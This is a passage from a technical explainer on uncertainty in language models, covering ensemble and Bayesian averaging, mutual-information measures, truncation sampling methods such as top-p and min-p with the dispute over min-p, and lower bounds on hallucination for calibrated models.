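| 1931, 1970 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 1951, 1990 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 1951, 1970 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 1931, 1990 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The only link between the dates is that the same network would have generated both. Averaging afresh for each date loses this link, so half the resulting biographies combine one network's birth year with the other's prize date. A real network would usually do better than this example suggests, because it would have learned that few people win prizes at 19 and would take the birth year into account. But many facts in a biography have no such obvious connection.

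Suppose that one model's most probable dates are both correct, but nobody knows which model's. A biography from a randomly drawn model gets both dates right with probability 0.41. If a developer picks one model and always uses it, that probability is either 0.81 or 0.01, depending on the model, which also averages 0.41. So drawing from the posterior doesn't make any single text more likely to be true.

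Updated averaging improves the forecast. Its log loss on the correct pair is 1.29 bits, compared with an average of 3.47 bits for picking one model, because the wrong model gives the correct pair a probability of only 0.01. Several biographies from different models would also disagree about the dates, so a reader could see that the dates are uncertain.

### Disagreement between models

The entropy of the averaged forecast splits into two parts:

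H[averaged forecast] = average over θ of H[p(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ)

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models' forecasts. The second is the mutual information between the text and the weights, which measures how much those forecasts differ. It equals the average KL divergence from each model's forecast to the averaged forecast.

For the scientist's birth year, the averaged forecast is 50/50 and has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own forecast has 0.47 bits, so the other 0.53 bits come from disagreement between the models. For both dates together, updated averaging gives a total of 1.68 bits, with 0.94 from uncertainty within each model and 0.74 from disagreement between them.

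The disagreement cannot exceed 1 bit here, because the text can reveal at most which of two equally probable models wrote it. Yet averaging the models afresh at each step gives a total of 2 bits, which leaves 1.06 for disagreement. This is too high because it counts the disagreement about the prize in full, as though the birth year had given no hint of which model was writing. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, worked out this decomposition for models that generate one token at a time. They note that only averaging over whole texts is fully consistent with it.

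### Five models and a birthday

Researchers usually treat the entropy within models as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement between models as epistemic uncertainty. This classification can be badly wrong when the models don't know a fact.

Suppose five models each spread their probability evenly over the 365 possible birthdays of an obscure painter. Each has an entropy of 8.5 bits, as does the average of their distributions, so the disagreement is zero. If five other models are each certain of a different day, each has zero entropy, and the disagreement is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits.

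On the usual reading, the first five models have no epistemic uncertainty, even though they have no information about the birthday and a birth certificate would settle it. Five models forecasting a fair draw from 365 lottery balls would get the same figures. The disagreement is zero because every training run led to the same forecast, so uncertainty about the weights doesn't affect this question. The missing information is part of the hidden situation w.

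Five models could also all repeat the same wrong date because they learned it from the same web page, and both terms would then be zero. Agreement among models is therefore only a weak reason to trust an answer, even though disagreement is a good reason to distrust it.

### Ensembles of translators

Malinin and Gales trained ten networks for each of two translation tasks and six for transcribing speech. In English-to-German translation, a single network scored 28.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaging the ten networks' predictions over whole texts raised the score to 29.9, and averaging them at each token raised it to 30.1. On clear speech, the share of wrong words fell from 5.6% to 4.5% with whole-text averaging and to 4.2% with token-by-token averaging.

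Averaging afresh therefore did slightly better, even though it loses the link between facts. Malinin and Gales suspect that this is because they used beam search, which looks for a highly probable output by choosing token by token. Updating may also concentrate the weight on too few networks. If one network gives every token 1.2 times the probability that another gives it, the odds between them pass 200 to 1 after 30 tokens, and the average is then practically one network's forecast. A translation model also has the relevant facts in the source sentence, so it matters less which network has learned which facts than it does when a model writes the scientist's biography without a source text.

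The ensembles also helped detect unfamiliar input in a way that a single network couldn't. When Malinin and Gales put French sentences into the English-to-German networks, the networks copied them with high confidence, so total entropy was lower than for ordinary English sentences. Total entropy scored 27% at telling the two apart, where guessing would score 50%. A measure of disagreement between the networks, which takes the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above, scored about 80%. With German sentences as input, total entropy scored 41% and disagreement 89%.

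The order reversed for finding bad translations of ordinary sentences. On a scale where 0% is useless and 100% is perfect, the best measure of total entropy scored 46% for German, and the best measure of disagreement scored 29%. This makes sense, because a translation can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the weights. Disagreement is more useful for detecting input unlike anything in the training data.

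### Cheaper posteriors

Training and running ten networks takes ten times as much computation as one, so recent work has looked for substitutes that need less. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) uses a training method that learns a mean and a variance for each weight with little extra computation. Drawing each weight from the bell curve they define produces any number of slightly different networks. Each network generates several candidate outputs, and the program keeps the candidate that is most similar to all the others on average. A claim that appears in only one network's outputs is unlikely to be in the chosen output.

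They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, to translate English into German. With only the mean weights, it scored 19.7 BLEU. Using four sets of weights drawn from the bell curve raised the score to 20.9, and using four from separate fine-tuning runs raised it to 21.2. All three methods made the same number of comparisons between candidates.

The evidence that the method reduces hallucination is weaker. Only one of its four versions beat ordinary fine-tuning on a measure of whether news summaries were consistent with their articles. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 27.5. Depending on how the researchers combined the candidates, the four draws scored 26.1 or 27.5, and the four separate runs scored 27.4 or 32.9.

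When Daheim and colleagues trained smaller translation networks from scratch, drawing several sets of weights from one bell curve gave no consistent benefit for the same computing budget. Using four independently trained networks raised BLEU from 36.1 to 38.3 on one German-to-English test, but they took four times as long to train. The gains were larger when the networks' outputs differed more. Four draws from a single bell curve may be too similar to include what a different training run would have learned.

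If four networks generate ten candidates each, comparing every candidate with every other takes 1,600 comparisons. Comparing candidates only within each network's pool takes 400, or 100 per network. Averaging the networks' predictions at every token needs fewer comparisons, but all the networks have to run together, either on one processor or on several that communicate heavily.

A more basic limit of this kind of Bayesian fine-tuning is that it leaves the original weights fixed. For Gemma, the bell curve covered only about 0.9 million weights that the researchers had added. Anything the model had learned or failed to learn about a painter's birthday in its original training was therefore the same in every draw. The posterior expresses uncertainty about how to do the new task, but much less about the facts a model uses when it writes from memory.

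Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Many Minds from One Model*, perturb a trained model without further training. They add random offsets to the numbers that pass through its normalisation layers, which keep those numbers on a similar scale. The offsets stay the same for an entire response, so this approximates drawing the weights once per text. Yang and Zhang argue that redrawing the offsets at every token would change the model partway through a chain of reasoning.

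The offsets use less than a megabyte of memory per response. Dropout, an older method that randomly switches off parts of a network, would need around 14 gigabytes to keep one draw fixed in a model with 7 billion weights. On MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 difficult exam questions, the perturbed models did about as well as the originals on a single attempt. With several attempts, they were more likely to give at least one correct answer than the originals were with more random sampling. The variety is therefore useful, though a user would still have to work out which answer was correct.

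Yang and Zhang say they are not doing exact Bayesian inference. They chose how much noise to add and used the same amount in every direction, because estimating the true shape of the posterior isn't feasible for a model of this size. The spread between their models therefore reflects this choice more than what the training data left uncertain. This spread is fine for generating varied answers but would be a poor basis for saying how certain an answer is.

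An ensemble can also help decide when not to answer. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, 2026) lets an ensemble commit to an answer only if the lowest probability any member gives it exceeds the highest probability any member gives an alternative. Otherwise the system returns a set of possible answers. For the scientist's birth year, the probabilities of 1931 and 1951 both range from 0.1 to 0.9 across members, so the system would not commit to either.

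On multiple-choice questions, the rule committed to an answer 73–91% of the time, and 89–98% of those answers were right. When Manchingal corrupted the accompanying text, the share of questions on which it committed fell from 87–92% to 65–71%. The rule also would not give a birthday in either of the five-model examples, so it avoids treating shared ignorance as certainty, but it can't catch an error that all the models share.

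### Asking one model twice

A single model can reveal ignorance that an ensemble misses. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2024) proposed asking a model a question, putting its answer into the prompt, and asking again. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, describe the method and adapt it to computer programs. It calculates the mutual information between successive answers:

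I(y₁; y₂) = Σ p(y₁, y₂) log [p(y₁, y₂) / (p(y₁) p(y₂))], summed over all pairs of answers

Suppose a user asks a model to name an Australian city. The model's answers may vary because many are correct, and "Perth" appearing in the prompt is not evidence that it is a better answer than "Hobart". If the second answer doesn't depend on the first, the mutual information between them is zero.

Suppose the question is the painter's month of birth. The model first gives every month a probability of 1/12. If the prompt then mentions that one answer to this question is June, a model that doesn't know the month should take this as evidence. Say it now gives June a probability of 0.8 and divides the rest equally among the other months. If it would respond the same way to any other month, the mutual information is 2.2 bits, out of a possible 3.6.

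The method keeps θ fixed and measures uncertainty about w. If the answers are independent once w is known, any dependence between them must come from w, so their mutual information can't exceed what one answer reveals about w. The method can therefore distinguish the painter's birthday from a lottery draw, which five models with even forecasts could not. It also uses the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, since treating its own guess as evidence indicates that the model had little other evidence.

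*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) tested the same idea on two types of artificial question. Each question of the first type had a randomly chosen answer that stayed fixed, so a model could memorise it. Each question of the second type got a new random answer every time it came up. When the prompt supplied an answer, the trained model adopted it for the first type, whether or not it was correct, and ignored it for the second. The method relies on this behaviour, but each question began with a symbol that indicated its type, and ordinary questions have no such label.

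Without a label, other tendencies in the model can distort the measure. A model that copies anything in its prompt will have high mutual information, which suggests ignorance, even when its answers vary only because several are acceptable. A model that avoids naming "Perth" twice will too, because its second answer depends on its first. A model that puts all its probability on a false answer gives that answer every time, so its mutual information is zero. The method therefore misses confident errors, just as an ensemble misses errors that all its members share.

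Longer outputs are also harder to measure. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues mostly used questions with answers of about one word, while Sharma and David worked with programs of around 200 tokens. The probability of any one such program is so small that a computer can round it to zero. Sharma and David also had to decide when two differently written programs count as the same answer, so they checked whether the programs would behave the same way on every input, up to a limited depth.

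Sharma and David give inconsistent accounts of how well this works. They report a strong correlation between uncertainty and correctness in their abstract, but a weak negative one in their list of contributions. They also tested a simplified version of semantic entropy, a related measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning. It did about as well when they counted every sampled program equally instead of using the model's own probabilities. For code, much of the useful signal seems to come from whether the programs agree.

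Ambiguous questions cause a different problem. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models often pick one interpretation of an ambiguous question and answer it consistently. Standard uncertainty scores were lower for these answers than for wrong answers to clear questions. Correct answers looked more uncertain when a question had several valid answers. A low score can therefore mean either that the model has learned the answer or that it has answered only one interpretation of an ambiguous question.

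One remedy, proposed in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), is to have a second model read the varied answers and judge whether they come from an unclear question or from missing knowledge. Another is to generate several clarified versions of the question and see how much the answers vary between them. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) objects that missing knowledge can also make these answers vary, because a model that guesses at random for every version will give different answers however clear the original question was. The paper therefore recommends measuring the spread of interpretations without looking at the answers.

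### Is uncertainty about weights too narrow?

When a user asks "When was President Bush born?", a model may have learned both presidents' birth dates and still split its probability between 1924 and 1946. Asking which Bush the user means would remove this uncertainty. Training more networks wouldn't, because they would all split the probability in the same way.

This is the kind of case behind the argument of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues that researchers should stop equating epistemic uncertainty with uncertainty about weights. They define it as whatever uncertainty an available experiment could reduce. Let C be the result of the experiment, such as a user's clarification or a retrieved document. The expected reduction is

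H[p(y | x)] − average over C of H[p(y | x, C)]

This is the earlier disagreement term with C in place of θ. If the model gives each of the two years a probability of 0.5, the total entropy is 1 bit. The user's clarification reduces that entropy to zero, so the whole bit counts as epistemic uncertainty.

The same formula covers several methods that researchers developed separately. Ling and colleagues (2024) measured how a model's answers change with the worked examples in its prompt, and classed this variation as aleatoric, although choosing better examples reduces it. Du and colleagues (2024) measured how far added text could shift a model's answers about a particular person or place. A large shift suggests that the model's own knowledge is uncertain, much as it does in the repeated-answer method.

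*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) also represents epistemic uncertainty without a posterior over weights. Like de Finetti, it treats this uncertainty as uncertainty about unobserved data, such as a student's answers to questions that a teacher hasn't asked yet.

*Textual Bayes* (Ross, Vouitsis and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weights fixed and treats the wording of the prompt as uncertain, applying Bayes' rule to it. A prompt gets a high posterior probability if it seemed sensible beforehand and leads the model to the right answers on a small set of examples. To sample from this posterior, the algorithm repeatedly has a language model propose a reworded prompt. If the new prompt has half the posterior probability of the old one, the algorithm accepts it half the time, after correcting for any tendency to propose one more than the other. Ross and colleagues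 report better accuracy and better uncertainty estimates on several benchmarks. The method also works with commercial models whose weights are secret.

Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, drop the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty because it is often unclear and, for many practical purposes, irrelevant. They instead ask whether uncertainty comes from the wording of the prompt, the random choice of tokens or the reader's interpretation. The survey *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) also calls the epistemic-aleatoric distinction too crude for language models.

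Distinguishing between kinds of uncertainty still matters for deciding what to do next. A system should ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question, look up a forgotten birthday, and offer several answers when several are right. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' definition is useful here because it ties each kind of uncertainty to an action that would reduce it. As they point out, most of these actions don't involve changing the weights.

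But uncertainty about weights remains important for errors that a model makes confidently. The translation networks that copied French sentences had low entropy, and their disagreement exposed the problem when a clearer sentence from the user would not have. The framework of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues can accommodate this, since it allows experiments that vary the weights. Their argument is best taken as a case for measuring other sources of uncertainty in addition to this one.

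Their definition is also awkward when no record of the painter's birthday survives. No available experiment can then reduce the uncertainty about the date, so that uncertainty becomes effectively aleatoric, like uncertainty about a lottery draw. The birthday and the lottery draw may well be equivalent for someone deciding what to do next, but they are very different for someone who wants to know whether a stated birthday is a guess about a fact.

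Researchers have to list the possible sources of uncertainty in advance and find suitable clarifications, documents or prompts to test each one, which is difficult in practice. Critics object that Bayesian methods can't deal with possibilities nobody has thought of. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues answer that a language model spreads its probability over all possible texts, including ones that nobody anticipated. How much this helps depends on how the model distributes probability among those texts.

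## Why do models sample implausible continuations?

A language model spreads its probability over all possible texts, including many that nobody would ever write. The formula that turns its scores into probabilities never outputs exactly zero. After "The capital of Australia is", a model can therefore produce "Sydney", but it can also produce "Volvo". "Sydney" is false but believable, because a careless author might write it. "Volvo" is implausible, because no reasonable hypothesis about the author, the genre or the facts makes it a likely next word. (A biography that combines two networks' dates has a different defect, since each date is plausible on its own.)

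### A forecaster who expects new words

Giving some probability to things one has never seen can be good Bayesian practice. Suppose a source of text draws on 1,000 possible words with unknown frequencies. A forecaster has seen 100 words from it, and these include only 20 different ones. The usual prior here is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the coin's uniform prior to more than two outcomes. In the forecast, it adds a fixed number to every word's count. The coin's prior added 1 for each side. Adding only 0.01 for each word expresses the expectation that a few words make up most of the text. A word that has appeared n times then gets the probability

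(n + 0.01) / (100 + 1,000 × 0.01) = (n + 0.01) / 110

Each unseen word gets 0.01/110, or about 1 in 11,000. There are 980 of them, so together they get 9.8/110, or about 9%.

The source probably uses only a few of the 980 words not yet seen, but the forecaster doesn't know which, so the forecast gives each of them some probability. A plug-in forecaster, who copies the observed frequencies, would give every unseen word a probability of zero, and the log loss would be infinite as soon as one appeared.

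This hedge is sensible in a forecast, but someone who writes by sampling from the forecast has to pick particular words. A sampled text of 20 words has an 82% chance of containing at least one of the 980, even if the writer updates the counts after each word. If the source uses only five of the 980, the first one sampled is almost certainly a word the source never uses.

### What a bad token costs in training

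The training penalty does little to discourage such hedges. Suppose a model gives 1% of its probability to nonsense at every token and divides the rest correctly. Every real continuation then has 99% of its true probability, and the expected log loss rises by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Yet the chance that a sampled text of 200 tokens contains at least one piece of nonsense is

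1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The opposite error raises the loss much more. If real text continues with a rare token 1% of the time and the model gives that token a one-in-a-million chance, the expected loss rises by 0.08 nats, eight times as much. The increase grows without limit as the model's probability for the token approaches zero. A model that can't distinguish possible tokens from impossible ones therefore has a lower expected loss if it gives both some probability. Minimizing the KL divergence in the other direction, from the model to the text, would have the opposite effect, because that divergence is infinite if the model gives any probability to something that never occurs.

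Log loss indirectly penalizes probability given to nonsense, because probabilities add up to one and that probability is taken from real continuations. Aboulalaâ therefore slightly overstates the case when he writes that log loss places no penalty on probability given to texts outside the training data. In his illustration, the tail (the many tokens with very low probabilities) holds 3% of the probability at each step, so a text of 500 tokens is practically certain to contain a bad token. Neither his 3% nor the 1% above is a measurement.

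One bad token can also lead to others, because the model treats it as evidence about the document. Suppose one training document in a thousand is garbled, and half the tokens in garbled documents are nonsense, compared with one in ten thousand elsewhere. After a single nonsense token, the probability that the document is garbled rises from 0.1% to 83%. This conclusion would be right if somebody had found the document, but here the token came from the model's own hedge, so the model makes the same mistake as the player who opened a box at random and then expected the prize.

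### Do fixed weights hedge too?

A network with one fixed θ does not average over every possible set of word frequencies as the Dirichlet forecaster does, so any similar smoothing has to come from training.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, suggest how this could happen. Developers often train on each document only once, so every step tests the network on text it has not seen. Suppose that in 1% of a group of similar contexts, the next word has never followed such a context before. If the network can't distinguish these contexts from the rest, it gets the lowest loss by giving new words a total probability of 1% in every context in the group. It would learn this rate from how often new words appear in training, much as the network in the earlier example learned to spread a painter's birthday over twelve months.

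There is some evidence that networks hedge. Chlon and colleagues found that language models leave probability for outcomes that have not yet appeared in a series of flips. For ordinary text, the evidence comes mainly from removing the least probable tokens before sampling. Hewitt and colleagues report the effect on MAUVE, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely generated text resembles human text. Removing unlikely tokens raised the score from 0.59 to 0.87 for the smallest GPT-2 model, and from 0.88 to 0.94 for the largest, which has 1.5 billion weights. So the tail does contain tokens that make generated text less like human text, but we can't tell from these scores whether hedging put them there.

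Hewitt and colleagues turn the idea into a formula:

p(next | θ, prompt) = λ × true distribution + (1 − λ) × smoothing distribution

The smoothing distribution is nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and its weight, 1 − λ, is close to zero. If the smoothing is exactly uniform, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and λ is at least 0.8, an impossible token has a probability of at most 0.2/50,000, or 4 in a million. Any token with a higher probability must be possible. Removing tokens before sampling is an attempt to undo the smoothing.

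A much older kind of model, which counts how often each word follows each sequence of four words, illustrates the danger of sampling an implausible word. One such model, whose predictions were mixed with a uniform distribution, wrote sensible text until it drew a word that it had never seen follow the previous four. It had never seen the new four-word sequence either, so only the uniform distribution was left and the text turned into gibberish. A neural network can recover more easily because it shares what it has learned between similar contexts.

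Hewitt and colleagues assume this mixture rather than measuring it. They also assume less smoothing where many words are possible, which they call their most tenuous assumption. They tried fixed minimum token probabilities from 0.0001 to 0.001, and even the lowest is 25 times the bound of 4 in a million. Either the real errors are less evenly spread than the formula implies, or thresholds this high also remove genuine continuations.

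### An output layer with too few numbers

A network could give probability to impossible tokens even if it had unlimited data and no reason to hedge. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) examines one possible cause, a limit in the network's last step. The network summarises the context in a list of numbers, around a thousand in the GPT-2 models, and calculates the scores of some 50,000 tokens from that list. Because the list is so much shorter than the vocabulary, the network can't express most conceivable forecasts of the next token.

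The paper's smallest example has three tokens, and the network summarizes the context as one number, h. The tokens' scores are 0.55h, 0.71h and 0.29h. Suppose their true probabilities are 0, 0.70 and 0.30. The first token's score always lies between the other two, so the network can't give it a probability near zero while keeping both of the others likely. The forecast with the lowest log loss is 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, so more training wouldn't stop the network from giving a third of the probability to an impossible token.

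Finlayson and colleagues also prove when a threshold is safe. Suppose the model gives every possible next token at least 90% of its true probability. Possible tokens then get at least 90% of the total, which leaves at most 10% for impossible ones. Any token above 10% must therefore be possible. This explains why thresholds can work in principle, but it hardly justifies the ones people use. A threshold of 0.0003 would be safe by this argument only if the model gave every possible token at least 99.97% of its true probability.

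A threshold would also fail in the three-token example, because the model gives the impossible token a higher probability than one of the possible ones. Finlayson and colleagues therefore designed a method that uses the output layer. It rejects a token if the token's true probability could be zero, given the forecast and a limit on the model's errors. In the example, it rejects the first token, at 0.33, and keeps the third, at 0.17.

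In tests on GPT-2, no method was best for every model size. When both were strict, the new method did better than a comparable threshold, with MAUVE scores of 0.90 and 0.87 on the largest model. Human judges preferred its text only narrowly, by 43% to 38% in one comparison and 48% to 47% in another. Using more information about the output layer raised the method's score, which is the best evidence that this layer causes some of the errors.

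The two explanations are compatible. Hewitt helped write both papers, and Finlayson and colleagues say that the errors probably have many sources. Better knowledge of a context should shrink a hedge. But an error from the output layer isn't uncertainty, and it should shrink only if the summary of the context gets larger. Neither paper measures how much of the tail comes from hedging and how much from the output layer.

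### Temperature, nucleus sampling and min-p

Programs usually limit unlikely tokens by adjusting the model's next-token probabilities before each draw. Temperature raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, which alone never removes a token. Values of T below 1 favour the most likely tokens, and values above 1 flatten the distribution.

Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen share, such as 90%. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p, which instead compares each token with the most probable one. With a setting of 0.1, min-p drops every token that has less than a tenth of the top token's probability.

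Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". These are some of the probabilities in per cent:

| Setting | "light" | "sunlight" | "water" | "moisture" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 98.3 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| T = 3 | 34.4 | 8.1 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| T = 3, then top-p | 38.2 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| T = 3, then min-p | 80.9 | 19.1 | 0 | 0 |

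A temperature of 3 moves most of the probability away from "light". Top-p still keeps 90% of this flattened distribution, so it includes many poor tokens. Min-p is less affected. If temperature is applied before min-p, a token is kept when its original probability is at least 0.1ᵀ times that of the top token, which is one thousandth when T is 3.

Min-p doesn't restore the original forecast, though. "Sunlight" is now about fifteen times as likely as it was at a temperature of 1.

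### What the repaired samples are samples of

Once a program changes the forecasts in any of these ways, it no longer samples exactly from the model's distribution over whole texts. The toy model from the second section gives "rain today" a probability of 0.12, "rain tomorrow" 0.28, "sun today" 0.45 and "sun tomorrow" 0.15. Suppose a rule drops tokens with a probability below 0.27. After "sun", "tomorrow" has a probability of 0.25, so the rule drops it and the probability of "sun today" rises from 0.45 to 0.60.

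Each step conditions the model by restricting the next token to an allowed set, but the whole procedure is not a form of conditioning. Conditioning the model on never producing "sun tomorrow" would divide the other three probabilities by 0.85, so "sun today" would get only 0.53. Truncation instead gives all the removed probability to texts that share the same beginning as the removed text.

The effect on long runs can be drastic. After three heads and one tail, the Bayesian forecaster's long runs settle at shares of heads that follow the posterior. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of heads after h heads and t tails becomes

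(1 + h)² / [(1 + h)² + (1 + t)²]

Whichever side is ahead gets an extra advantage, and every run eventually produces only heads or only tails. At a temperature of 2, every run settles at half heads. Neither result reflects the posterior, although the underlying forecasts are still exactly Bayesian. Researchers who use repeated generation to measure uncertainty therefore need unmodified samples, or their measurements will reflect the sampling settings as well as the model. Herbold and Lemmerich say that changing the temperature effectively means using a different language model, and that it is poorly understood how sampling methods affect estimates of uncertainty.

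### Rare truths and common errors

A rule based only on probability can't distinguish an unlikely truth from an equally unlikely mistake. Hewitt and colleagues found that for a document starting with "Donald", the second-largest GPT-2 model gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96. Nucleus sampling set to 95% then allowed only "Trump", so the model could never write about any other Donald. Min-p would do the same at its recommended settings of 0.05 and 0.1, because all the other tokens together have only 4% of the probability. Hewitt and colleagues warn that truncation, including their own method, may stop models from mentioning names and topics that are already rare.

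Eta-sampling drops a token only if its probability is below both a small fixed threshold and a second threshold that falls as the model's probabilities for the next token become more spread out. In 294 comparisons of long documents, judges preferred eta-sampling 53% of the time and nucleus sampling 40%. But on a prompt that listed countries and their capitals, nucleus sampling kept only the correct capital, while eta-sampling also allowed words that didn't fit the list, so a stricter rule may suit factual questions better than essays.

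None of these rules reliably removes believable errors. If careful and careless authors together give "Sydney" a probability of 0.20, top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.1 both keep it. A temperature of 0.5 lowers its probability to 0.06, but only because most authors are right. If 60% of them wrote "Sydney", the same temperature would raise it to 0.69. For the painter whose birthday the model did not retain, min-p keeps all twelve months, while top-p at 0.9 keeps eleven and drops one that could be correct. The next section explains a lower bound, based on missing mass, on errors in such guesses about rarely mentioned facts.

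### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claim that min-p improves both the quality and the variety of text, especially at high temperatures. They tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a temperature of 1.5, it scored 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. At a temperature of 0.7, it scored 35.2% with min-p and 36.1% with top-p. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the score with min-p stayed near 25% even at a temperature of 3, while the score with top-p fell below 1%. Guessing would also give 25%, so the GPQA result is better evidence that the model could still produce valid answers than that it could reason.

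Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined this evidence and rejected the claim. Nguyen and colleagues had people rate stories but at first left out the scores for ordinary sampling without truncation, a third of the data. They also pooled all conditions, including some with top-p set to 0.1, which produced nearly identical stories, in one statistical test. Schaeffer and colleagues ran twelve separate tests on the high-variety setting. Min-p was significantly better in five of them, but in only one after a correction for the number of tests.

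They also tested nine models on GSM8K at 31 temperatures, with six settings for each truncation method. When every method got the same amount of tuning, min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the others. A second run with a different prompt format gave nearly the same results, although min-p scored higher for two models.

Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second study of human ratings. They say it reinforced their findings, and they still claim in the revised paper that min-p has an advantage in quality and variety. Schaeffer and colleagues interpret the new ratings as evidence against this, because min-p was ahead only in conditions where all the methods scored worse than they did at lower temperatures.

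Schaeffer and colleagues have the better case on the general claim. Nguyen and colleagues defend comparisons at a fixed temperature because users often choose one in advance, and min-p does seem to help users who are committed to a high temperature. But much of the probability that min-p removes from the tail was put there by the high temperature. A user who wants correct answers can lower the temperature instead, and at lower temperatures the methods perform about equally. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that all the common methods do equally well after equal tuning, but say that this needs more research.

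Aboulalaâ writes, without giving a source, that several frontier models now reject sampling settings other than their defaults. If those defaults include truncation, outsiders can't sample exactly from these models' own distributions, which makes it harder to interpret tests that treat the models' outputs as posterior samples.

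## Why would a well-calibrated model state falsehoods?

Suppose a painter's birthday appears nowhere in the training data. With no other clue, a model should give each of the 365 possible days the same probability. This forecast is calibrated because one in 365 of the dates given a probability of 1/365 is correct. It also has the lowest possible expected log loss, 8.5 bits. But if the model answers by sampling a day from this forecast, it will be wrong 364 times in 365.

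In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

It is easy to understand how a model could lack information about one person's birthday, but harder to estimate how often it will lack such information, because nobody can list the facts that the training data left out.

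### Possible worlds and arbitrary facts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a minimum rate of false statements under otherwise ideal conditions. First, a world w is drawn from a prior over possible worlds. This world determines which statements are true and how often each appears in documents. The training data D are n documents drawn independently from w. Each document contains at most one relevant statement, and all the statements are true. A learning algorithm then turns D into a model, which writes new documents without a prompt.

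Kalai and Vempala also make two assumptions about the facts. The first is that they are sparse, meaning that false statements greatly outnumber true ones. For birthdays, there are 364 false dates for every true one. The second is that they are regular, meaning that, given the training data, all statements that did not appear in it are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in future documents.

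Regularity makes the facts arbitrary, meaning that no pattern in the data reveals which are true. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its reviews. A reader who knows what other people ate for lunch still can't tell whether the sentence is true. By contrast, a model can learn the rule behind 572 < 120,523, so the theory does not imply that it will get such statements wrong.

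Birthdays are slightly irregular, because knowing a person's birthday rules out the other 364 dates for that person. Kalai and Vempala allow for this with a weaker version of the assumption, in which an unseen statement can be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. The guarantee gets weaker as r grows.

### Facts that appear once

The missing mass is the probability that the next document will state a fact absent from the training data. Nobody can observe it directly, but in 1953 I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a method for estimating it from the facts that appear exactly once in that data.

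Suppose ten documents each give one person's birthday. Four give Ada's, three give Ben's, and Carla's, Dev's and Ema's appear once each. If one document is removed at random, there is a 3 in 10 chance that it is about Carla, Dev or Ema and so gives a birthday found in none of the other nine. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is therefore 0.3.

The same argument works in general. If a random document states a certain fact with probability π, the fact appears exactly once among n documents with probability nπ(1 − π)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n and adding up over all facts gives

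expected share of documents with a fact seen once = Σ π(1 − π)ⁿ⁻¹

The right side is also the expected missing mass after n − 1 documents, because (1 − π)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that none of them states the fact. For large n, the estimate is usually within about 1/√n of the true missing mass.

The facts seen once only indicate how many others the documents left out. A model with a perfect memory would get Carla's birthday right, because it is in the data. Three of the five people in the example appear once, but the estimate is 3/10 because it divides by the number of documents, which is ten.

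### The lower bound

Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

false statements ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

The left side is the probability that the model's next document contains a false statement. Miscalibration, defined below, measures how far the model's output departs from the frequencies of real text. The term e⁻ˢ is the largest possible ratio of true statements to false ones, about 1/364 for birthdays.

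If real documents state a fact absent from the model's training data 30% of the time, a calibrated model must also produce statements absent from that data about 30% of the time. Nearly all the statements of this kind that it could produce are false, and it can't distinguish the true ones, so nearly all of those it does produce will be false.

Suppose a million documents give birthdays in the same proportions as the ten above, and the model is perfectly calibrated. With 90% confidence, the bound is 0.3 − 0.082 − 0.005, so at least 21% of the model's birthday statements are false. At 99% confidence, the 0.082 term grows to 0.82, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative. The slight irregularity of birthdays weakens the bound further. The bound is more informative for facts like the tuna sandwich, which have so many false alternatives that this term is almost zero.

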